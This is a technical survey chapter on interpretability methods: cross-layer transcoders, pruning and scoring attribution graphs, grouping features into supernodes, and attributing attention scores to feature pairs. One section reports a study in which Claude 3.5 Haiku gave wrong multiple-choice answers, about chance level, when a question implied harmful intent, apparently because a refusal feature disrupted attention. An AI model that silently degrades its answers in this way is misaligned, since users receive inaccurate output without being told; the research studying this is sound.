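In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem goes beyond repeated features, and that the training objective encourages CLTs to leave out real intermediate steps. They demonstrate this on a tiny network whose weights they set by hand, so they know exactly how it works.

The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). In other words, it checks that a differs from b and that c differs from d. Its first layer has four neurons:

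ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a = 1 and b = −1, the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. If a and b are equal, both output 0. The outputs of all four neurons therefore sum to the number of pairs that differ. The second layer has a single neuron, which subtracts 1 from this sum and applies ReLU, so it outputs 1 only when both pairs differ.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network's outputs perfectly. The second PLT read the first layer's results, as the network's second-layer neuron does. The CLT had no active second-layer features. Instead, four of its first-layer features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. The resulting graph shows a one-step lookup table, but the network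 needs two steps, because it can't produce the answer without the second-layer neuron.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. To represent both steps, the CLT would have to activate features at both layers, and each would add to the penalty. Letting an already active first-layer feature write to another layer adds less than activating a separate feature would. For example, four decoder vectors of length 1, concatenated, have a length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4.

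If this also happens in language models, CLT features should be concentrated in the early layers. In GPT-2 Small, Lange and colleagues found that the first layer of their CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while PLTs trained in the same way had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the attribution in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, but in PLT graphs it built up steadily with depth. The Gemma comparison is weaker evidence because the CLT and the PLTs came from different research groups, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

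Active features are not always as concentrated in the early layers as they are in GPT-2. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base, and the number of active features peaked at layer 16, among the layers hardest to reconstruct. The early layers still had more active features than their low error would suggest, which fits the idea that an early feature can write to many later layers while counting as only one active feature.

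Lange and colleagues also describe a case where the two kinds of transcoder lead to different explanations. Gemma-2-2B can complete the text of the MIT software licence, including the word "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the PLT graph, features that promote forms of "sell" combine with features that promote present-tense verbs in lists. In the CLT graph, the features that promote "sell" connect mostly to token features in the first two layers, as if the model had just memorised the text.

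The verb features seem to matter in the original model. They activated on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the CLT. But they concede that the original model may have memorised the licence, in which case the intermediate structure would be an artifact of the PLTs.

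One reader of an online version of the paper argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on numbers other than +1 and −1. Lange and colleagues found the idea interesting, but replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still compute the answer differently, just as people can multiply by different methods. Another reader thought the licence case might only show that this CLT had missed one feature. They replied that the loss function makes such omissions systematic.

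The most direct fix would be to penalise the length of each decoder vector separately, so that four vectors receive four times the penalty of one. One reader who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting features write only to nearby layers, which would prevent long shortcuts but not short ones.

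Goodfire's CLT raises a similar concern about lookup tables. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small has to continue with a later year. Earlier research found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it, across a wide range of starting years. Some of the CLT's features did something similar, but one affected the prediction only when the starting year was 11. But Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, and notes that using many might have produced a cleaner circuit.

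PLTs are not a safe alternative. Olah's false feature appeared in a transcoder for a single layer, and Ameisen and colleagues found that the two kinds of transcoder predicted the effects of interventions similarly well. It seems sensible to build both graphs where possible and to treat a missing intermediate step in a CLT graph as an open question.

### Which variants work best

The 2025 replication compared many designs on GPT-2. Its main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens rather than error nodes. CLTs generally did better than PLTs, even with equal numbers of parameters, but the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found hardly any difference in accuracy when either kind replaced the MLP layers of an image classifier.

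Researchers have tried several ways to get the benefits of CLTs with less compute, with mixed results. One attempt added a skip connection, a linear map from an MLP layer's input to its predicted output, alongside the sparse features. On GPT-2, this lowered the reconstruction error of PLTs but did not raise their replacement scores. The researchers suspect that the linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers. On a Llama model with a billion parameters, the skip connection helped somewhat, but less than CLTs did.

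End-to-end tuning trains the transcoders to make the whole replacement model predict the same tokens as the original. It reduced the KL divergence between the two models' predictions from 0.33 to 0.20. It also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705, so better predictions do not guarantee that features account for more of the computation.

Another design choice is how to limit the number of active features. In the replication, JumpReLU worked best for CLTs, although it needed careful tuning. It worked less well for Zhuo and colleagues on Qwen3-8B-Base, where 41.2% of features were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating, and 32.17% of the variance in the MLP outputs remained unexplained. Dropping the penalty and keeping the ten strongest features in each of the 36 layers cut the unexplained variance to 27.64%. Keeping the 360 strongest across all layers together lowered it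 slightly more, to 27.07%, with 3.2% dead features. Most of the improvement therefore came from fixing the number of active features, and much less came from letting the CLT distribute them freely across layers.

### Training costs

A CLT needs a separate decoder matrix for every pair of layers that it connects. For a 16-layer model, a CLT has 136 decoder matrices, while PLTs have 16. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and three times as much training data, they estimate 3,844 hours, or about 20 days on eight GPUs. They also found that CLTs perform at least as well as PLTs for the same amount of training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features to reach a given quality.

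Storage can also be an obstacle. According to the 2025 replication, the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens take up more than 130 terabytes. Most research groups therefore keep only a small, constantly refilled sample.

Newer software has made training more accessible. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, using eight H100s and 300 million tokens. Compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to 4. Zhuo and colleagues made each training step 2.9 times faster by computing only the active features' contributions to the output, and released the weights of their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base. Researchers who use a published CLT like this one don't have to train their own and need compute only for their graphs.

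## Reducing a full graph to a readable one

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, too many to read, but most of them barely affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues first prune the graph, which typically cuts the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they then group similar nodes by hand.

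### Ranking nodes by influence

Pruning requires a measure of how much each node matters to the output. The pruning algorithm uses influence, which counts indirect paths as well as direct edges:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Each edge now gives the share of the target's input that comes from the source.
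3. Multiply the shares along a path to get the strength of that path.
4. Add up the strengths of all paths from a node to the output.

A computer can do the last two steps for all nodes at once. If N is a matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then N contains the strengths of all one-step paths, N² those of all two-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix is their sum,

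N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. If the graph includes several candidate output tokens, a node's influence is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

In the toy network from earlier, C receives edges of 2.0 from A, −0.5 from B and 0.5 from an error node. The absolute values sum to 3.0, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The output receives 3.0 from C and 1.0 from A, which gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The influences are then:

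| Node | Direct path | Path through C | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 2/3 × 0.75 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.75 | none | 0.75 |
| B | none | 1/6 × 0.75 = 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Error | none | 1/6 × 0.75 = 0.125 | 0.125 |

Judged by direct edges alone, A would look only a third as important as C.

### Pruning nodes and edges

The algorithm sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones as long as their combined share of the total influence stays within a threshold. In the toy network, the four influences add up to 1.75. A and C together account for 86% of this, and adding B would bring the share to 93%. With a threshold of 90%, the algorithm therefore keeps A and C and deletes B and the error node.

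The algorithm then prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. Each edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges up to a second threshold. With B and the error node gone, A supplies all of C's input. The edges from A to C and from C to the output each score 0.75, and the edge from A to the output scores 0.25. A threshold of 98% keeps all three.

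The pruned graph is easier to read, but it leaves out B's inhibition of C. B's contribution of −0.5 exactly cancelled the error node's 0.5, so A's contribution of 2.0 now seems to explain all of C's activation of 2.0. A reader can't tell from the pruned graph that switching off B would raise C to 2.5.

Absolute values can also make a node look more important than it is. Suppose A's direct edge to the output were −1.0 instead of 1.0. A would then add 3.0 through C and subtract 1.0 directly, so its net contribution would fall from 4.0 to 2.0, but its influence would still be 0.75. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero instead, but B would then have no influence, however strongly it inhibited C.

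Their default thresholds are 80% for nodes and 98% for edges. They call these values arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve important paths while keeping graphs manageable. The same threshold can leave very different numbers of nodes. *DifFRACT* applied these defaults to the image generator FLUX.1, which has separate streams for image and text. A few features had much of the influence in the image stream, so reaching 80% of the influence took a smaller fraction of features there than in the text stream.

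Computing a full graph for a long prompt and then deleting most of it wastes computation. An adaptive method starts from the output and computes incoming edges only for the most influential nodes found so far. It then updates its influence estimates and repeats until it has explored a chosen number of nodes.

### Measuring what a graph explains

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the fraction of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. It defines the replacement score as the fraction of paths from input tokens to the output that run entirely through features. Researchers calculate the replacement score as the share of influence that comes from input tokens rather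 than error nodes.

If A and B in the toy network receive input only from tokens, the unpruned graph has a replacement score of 0.875, because the error node accounts for the other 0.125. Its completeness score is higher, at 0.95, because only C receives any input from an error node, and five sixths of C's input comes from features.

Completeness gives partial credit for a node whose inputs are mostly features, while the replacement score counts only paths with no error nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues' CLT and PLT graphs had similar completeness scores, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. PLT graphs tend to have longer paths, with more steps at which errors can enter. If features supplied 80% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence would be free of errors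 after two steps but only 41% after four.

Scores for prompts of different lengths may not be comparable. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* uses features that each summarise a whole turn of a conversation, and reports that both scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six. The cause is unknown, but one possibility is that longer conversations spread the computation over more features.

To score a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the deleted nodes as errors. They did this at four thresholds for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

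| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 95% to 80% removes more than three quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. Going from 80% to 70% removes only 28 more nodes and lowers completeness by another 0.12.

These scores can occasionally improve even when pruning makes the graph explain less. In the August 2025 replication, Lindsey and colleagues fold each deleted feature's contribution into the error node at the same layer and position. If B and the error node in the toy network share a layer and position, their contributions of −0.5 and 0.5 cancel. Deleting B would then raise the replacement score from 0.875 to 1.

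In the replication, the researchers also tested how to combine pruning with the sparsity penalty used in training, since both reduce the number of features in a graph. Relying on the penalty alone or pruning too heavily gave worse replacement scores for a graph of a given size. They recommend training transcoders with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess. For a graph with 20 features per token, that means training with 100 to 200. A plausible reason is that the training penalty applies to all text alike, while pruning can keep the features that matter for a particular output.

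### Supernodes

Many of the nodes left after pruning are near-duplicates, partly because transcoders tend to split one concept into several narrower features. In one graph, Ameisen and colleagues group three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts into one supernode. They do this because all that matters on this prompt is that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

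The researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes. Depending on what they want to show, they group features that activate in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. A member can have other meanings as long as it has the relevant one. Their Michael Jordan supernode, for instance, includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

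The strength of an edge between two supernodes is a weighted average over the nodes in the target supernode. Each node contributes the total share of its input that comes from the source supernode, and nodes that get much of their input from their own supernode count for less. Suppose one target node gets 60% of its input from the source and none from its own supernode, while another gets 20% from the source and 50% from its own. Their weights are 1 and 0.5, so the edge strength is (1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5, or about 0.47.

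### Reading the acronym graph

The graph with the "digital" features comes from the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym. From the tokens to the output, the main steps are:

1. The words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for that word.
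2. Attention heads carry information about these words to the last position. There it activates features that promote the right letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A".
3. These features feed others that promote longer parts of the answer, "say DA_" and then "say DAG".
4. The "say DAG" features raise the logit of "DAG". The earlier groups also have direct edges to it through attention heads.

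Other features detect that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym already starts with N, and these also raise the logit. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph doesn't explain.

To test this interpretation, they suppressed one supernode at a time by setting its features to the negative of their normal activations, then measured the activity of the others. Suppressing the features for a word reduced the activity of the matching letter features. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also reduced the activity of "say DA_", as expected from the graph.

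These results support the graph, but the test was fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the one that lowered the logit most. They also held attention patterns fixed, which almost guarantees that a direct edge in the graph will have the predicted effect. Effects further along a path, such as the effect of "Digital" on "say DA_", are therefore more informative.

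The grouping of features into supernodes also affected the results. Suppressing "say _A" at the original strength barely changed the logit, partly because that supernode contains only one feature, while "say D_" contains six. Suppressing "say _A" five times as strongly did have an effect. A supernode can therefore seem unimportant just because the researcher has put few features in it.

### How subjective is the grouping?

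Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping features by hand is somewhat subjective and probably loses information. They did not measure how coherent their supernodes were, leaving readers to judge, and they did not calculate completeness for their simplified diagrams. These diagrams can make the computation look much simpler than it is because they often leave out necessary but "boring" features, such as one that recognises a mathematics problem.

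Labels can be wrong too. Researchers studying addition at first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct the label by checking the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. Most features can't be checked this way, and the researchers expect it to be even harder to tell apart, for example, dozens of features related to refusal.

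### Tools for building and viewing graphs

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for making attribution graphs of openly available models. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the Anthropic Fellows programme. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues explain in *circuit-tracer* (2025), the user supplies a prompt, a model and transcoders already trained for that model. The library then builds the graph and prunes it to thresholds the user sets. It can also run interventions on the graph's features. By default, the graph covers the ten most probable next tokens, or fewer if a smaller number already makes up 95% of the probability.

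The library works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open-source tools for feature circuits supported at most 2 billion. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps most of their weights on disk and loads them when needed. As a result, a graph for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 fits on a free cloud GPU.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers the same functions without programming. Clicking a node shows its strongest incoming and outgoing edges, texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. Users can pin nodes they consider important, group them into supernodes and share the result as a link. By August 2025, people had made over 7,000 graphs on the site.

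Hanna and colleagues demonstrated the library by asking Gemma-2 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which has become the standard test question for this kind of work. The model's graph included features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. The researchers suppressed those features and amplified the features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. On a reworded version of the Dallas question, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. The library made this experiment fairly easy, but the researchers still had to label and group the features themselves.

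### Automating the grouping

Fully annotating a graph by hand can take one or two hours, so several groups have tried to automate it. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors or their edges, but neither method produced all the groupings they needed.

The simplest way to group features into supernodes is to have a language model do it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sort the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

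The automatic groups were compared with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model read a summary of each supernode and tried to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. When it had to pick out texts that activated the supernode's features, it scored 82% for both. The method also found a supernode for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas.

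But these scores mostly measure whether a group has a clear theme, not whether its members have the same role in the computation. Patel and colleagues ignore the features' layers, positions and edges. Their labels were too coarse to capture the known structure on arithmetic, where features with similar descriptions can have different roles.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by their roles, using two lists of attributions. One list records how much each input token contributed to the neuron, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. The method combines the input and output similarities with a harmonic mean, so two neurons count as similar only if both lists match. For example, similarities of 0.9 for inputs and 0.1 for outputs give a score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. This helps to separate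 neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. With 16 groups, 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a standard clustering method. The researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

A third method, probe prompting, checks how each feature behaves on new text. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses a language model to write four or five prompts that resemble the original but vary its content. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role based on where it activates. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph activated on "is". On the other prompts it also activated on "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital". The rules therefore labelled it "say capital", although its activation on "is" alone might suggest that it detects that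 word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

Birardi and Paulo tested their groups by intervention, which is stronger evidence than a clear label. Starting from questions about each of the other 49 states, they suppressed that state's features and amplified those from the Dallas graph to see whether the answer changed to "Austin". They counted a success if any of several combinations of supernodes worked:

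| Features amplified | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Automatic supernodes | 40 |
| Human supernodes | 38 |
| Most influential features, ungrouped | at most 6 |
| Random features | 0 |

The low score for the most influential features shows that the labels add information beyond influence. The automatic groups were not much simpler than the pruned graph, though. They contained 458 features, compared with 21 in the human version, which helps explain their higher completeness (0.83 against 0.70).

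On other topics, swaps between any two states worked 73% of the time, but swaps between the first names of painters worked only 19%. Birardi and Paulo could not tell whether the grouping, the graphs or the transcoder caused the failures. All four topics they tried involve recalling a fact in two steps, so it is unclear how well the method would work on other kinds of reasoning.

Another option is to compare graphs without labelling their nodes. Network motif analysis, which comes from biology, counts small wiring patterns and checks which are more common than in randomly rewired graphs. One is the feedforward loop, in which one node affects another both directly and through a third, as A affects the output in the toy network. These counts describe a graph's shape but not what any of its nodes do.

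When labels take little effort to produce, researchers can search many graphs for ones worth reading. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia and had a language model pick out ten for people to review. Two proved interesting. One was for the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma-2 continued with "Fork". Many features related to rivers were active, although the text doesn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

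## Explaining where attention looks

The graphs described so far freeze every head's attention pattern, so they show what information moved between token positions but not why a head attended to one position rather than another. On some prompts, that is the part of the computation a reader most wants to understand.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from the "Sally" features at the name's first appearance to the output "Sally". This edge shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why it copied that word instead of another.

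The other prompt asks what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B, and the graph has a direct edge from the letter B in the list of options to the B in the answer. The graph doesn't show how the model chose 1945. It could look much the same if Haiku had picked an option at random.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention head compares two positions by turning each one's residual stream into a shorter vector. It multiplies the stream at the current position, x_q, by a matrix W_Q to get a query vector. It multiplies the stream at an earlier position, x_k, by another matrix W_K to get a key vector. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

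score = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

A function called softmax then converts the scores for all available positions into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1.

Before the softmax, the score is linear in each of the two streams if the other stays fixed. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each stream as a sum of features plus a bias and an error, then multiply out the product:

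score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ) + terms that involve a bias or an error.

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query position, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key position, and fᵢ and fⱼ are the directions of these features. Each term is a QK attribution, the contribution of one pair of features to the score. (Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which makes W_QK depend on position too.)

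In a variant of the first prompt, the aunt's name is Mary Sue, the text ends with "Aunt Mary", and Haiku continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that attention from "Mary" to "Sue" was helped by "Mary" features on the query side matching features for the token after "Mary" on the key side, and by features for the name of an aunt or uncle matching each other across the two sides. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Activations are in brackets, and the last factor in each product is the strength of the pair's connection through W_QK.

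| Query feature | Key feature: token after "Mary" (3) | Key feature: name of aunt or uncle (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 |
| Name of aunt or uncle (1) | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 |

The four terms add up to a score of 4.9. If the head can attend to only one other position, which scores 2.9, softmax gives "Sue" a weight of 0.88. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side lowers the score for "Sue" to 2.7 and its weight to 0.45.

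But if the other position scored 6.9, the weight on "Sue" would be only 0.12, even though the table would be the same. QK attributions explain a position's score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. Liu and Deng, who compute the alignment between every pair of autoencoder features at a head, point out the same limitation. Kamath and colleagues can also compute attributions for the competing positions, including negative ones, but they have to inspect these by hand to find what kept a head from attending elsewhere.

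The number of feature pairs is a practical problem. With 100 active features at each position, a head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions, and doubling the number of active features quadruples this. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions if each token can attend to itself and all earlier ones, so a single head has 2.1 million terms.

Researchers therefore sort the terms by size and read the largest. They can also add up all the terms that involve one feature. In the table, the terms for "Mary" add up to 3.2. Neither method shows which heads to examine.

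### Dividing an edge among heads

Kamath and colleagues find the heads that matter for an edge by calculating how much each head contributed to it. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because an edge can span many layers and combine a very large number of paths through heads. They avoid the problem by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. An edge can then combine paths through several heads in the same layer, but no path goes through more than one head.

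The part of an edge that passes through attention is a sum over heads. Head h contributes

aₛ × aₜ × (vₜ · W_h vₛ) × A_h,

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, vₛ and vₜ are their decoder vectors, W_h is the matrix that determines what the head copies, and A_h is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Kamath and colleagues call this contribution a head loading.

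Suppose aₛ × aₜ is 4. A head with a copying strength (vₜ · W_h vₛ) of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 contributes 1.6. Another head has a copying strength of 1.0 but an attention weight of only 0.1, so it contributes 0.4. The first head therefore accounts for 80% of their combined contribution, and its QK attributions are the ones to read.

Unlike with transcoders, edges that pass through an MLP layer in this design are not linear, so they may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the current prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping transcoders and adding learned features for the attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions.

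### Back to Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question

Researchers already knew that language models have induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern: if A was followed by B earlier in the text, and A appears again, the head attends to B and promotes it. The new method shows which features Haiku uses to do this in the Aunt Sally prompt:

1. At the first "Sally", a group of heads attends to the preceding "Aunt". The scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on the key side.
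2. These heads copy information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" position, where features for the name of an aunt or uncle become active.
3. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend back to "Sally". Their scores combine a general preference for names with a specific preference for names of aunts and uncles.
4. These heads copy "Sally" forward, which activates features that promote the word as the next token.

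To test the third step, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the "Sally" position, but only from the keys of the heads that carried the edge. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This required changing between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. Freezing the attention patterns of all other heads cut the number needed by more than half, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

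In the multiple-choice question, the important heads attend to positions with "correct answer" features. Part of the score comes from the bias on the query side, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Features indicating that a multiple-choice answer is due strengthen this tendency. Kamath and colleagues could change Haiku's answer by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and adding them to those of another option.

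This still doesn't explain how Haiku recognises that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question itself, but error nodes hide the rest of the computation.

Sometimes the important step is the choice of head. Haiku answers "Yes" when it has to say whether a banana is yellow, and "No" when the colour is red. In both cases, features on the word "banana" feed the features that lead to the answer, but different heads carry the information. The small differences between those inputs don't explain why the answers differ. A match between banana and yellow features raises the attention scores of one group, the "concordance heads", and lowers those of another, the "discordance heads". Banana and red features do the reverse.

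On the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries, which changed the answer to "No". They found no clear evidence that Haiku first recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question. The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

### When harmful intent changes the answer

A preliminary study in Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates* applied the method to a safety question. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When they added a statement before each question to suggest that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

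The researchers considered three explanations. One was that the harmful context changes which option the model represents as correct. But in 93% of cases, the "correct answer" features were still more active on the correct option. Another was that the heads still select the correct option but a later step reverses the choice. The heads would then attend more to the correct option, but they often attended more to the wrong one.

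The evidence supported the remaining explanation, that refusal features interfere with the heads. One such feature normally activates when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. On the query side, this feature interacts negatively with key-side features that detect harmful phrases. At a typical answer-selecting head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features. It therefore seems to lower attention to whatever the model represents as harmful, which can leave the wrong option with the higher score.

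Steering against this one feature restored accuracy to 93%. Changing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, which is good evidence that the feature affects accuracy through attention.

The role of harm detection is less clear. Strengthening a harm feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but suppressing it on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, possibly because harm detection is spread across many features and layers. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways that Anthropic has not explained.

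Before assistant training, the base model still answered every question correctly when the harmful statement was present. Assistant training must therefore have introduced the behaviour, but it is unclear whether it created the mechanism or repurposed an existing one.

### One head on all kinds of text

Names like "answer-selection head" describe what a head does on the prompts under study. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for examining a head on a broad range of text. They report that a head's behaviour there rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

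One attention head in Haiku was known to help calculate the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis revealed that it also attends between the parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and between the parts of years, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776. The head's query and key vectors form a separate cluster for each behaviour, which suggests that it has three unrelated functions.

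Even then, the attributions did not give a complete rule. The features suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

An answer-selecting head turned out to have a broader role. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. On the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, including a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers, it attended to content that the model's features had marked as relevant and copied it. These features differed between examples, but the head's key matrix mapped them to similar directions. Luger and colleagues suspect that this is one general behaviour, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test. For the harmful-intent study, this makes the label too narrow but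 not necessarily wrong.

Controlled prompts can mislead in the other direction, by making a head look simpler than it is. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of these, one head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the other cities. On ordinary text the pattern was much less clear. For example, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. The tokens alone could not explain this, because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

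A version of the tool is now available on Neuronpedia for more than 36,000 heads in 37 open models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*).

### Learning features for queries and keys

An attention head that does three unrelated jobs is a poor unit for a graph, for the same reason a polysemantic neuron is. A single computation may also be spread across several heads, and methods that decompose a model's weights try to detect this. Luger and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know how to do for attention layers what transcoders do for MLP layers.

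One candidate is low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with many small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head writes in a single direction, so its output is as simple as a transcoder feature's. The way a head compares queries and keys is harder to simplify. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), performance dropped markedly when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original model, so the researchers kept them at full size.

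Neuronpedia can now build graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that contain both transcoder features and Lorsa heads. Clicking a Lorsa head shows the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. These graphs have nodes for attention itself, but a behaviour that writes in many directions, such as copying whatever word comes next in a pattern, may be split among many nodes.

Other researchers try to simplify the comparison between queries and keys directly. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues look for small subspaces in which a query and a key must align to produce a high score. In language models, they found subspaces for categories of meaning and for tracking which items in a text belong together, and they could attribute attention scores to these subspaces. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via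 Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model to attend to fewer positions.

In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, a blog post from November 2026, nuppal (2026) trains separate transcoders for the queries and keys of every layer in GPT-2. Both read the residual stream. The query transcoder predicts each head's query vector as a bias plus a sum of learned directions,

q̂ = b + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …,

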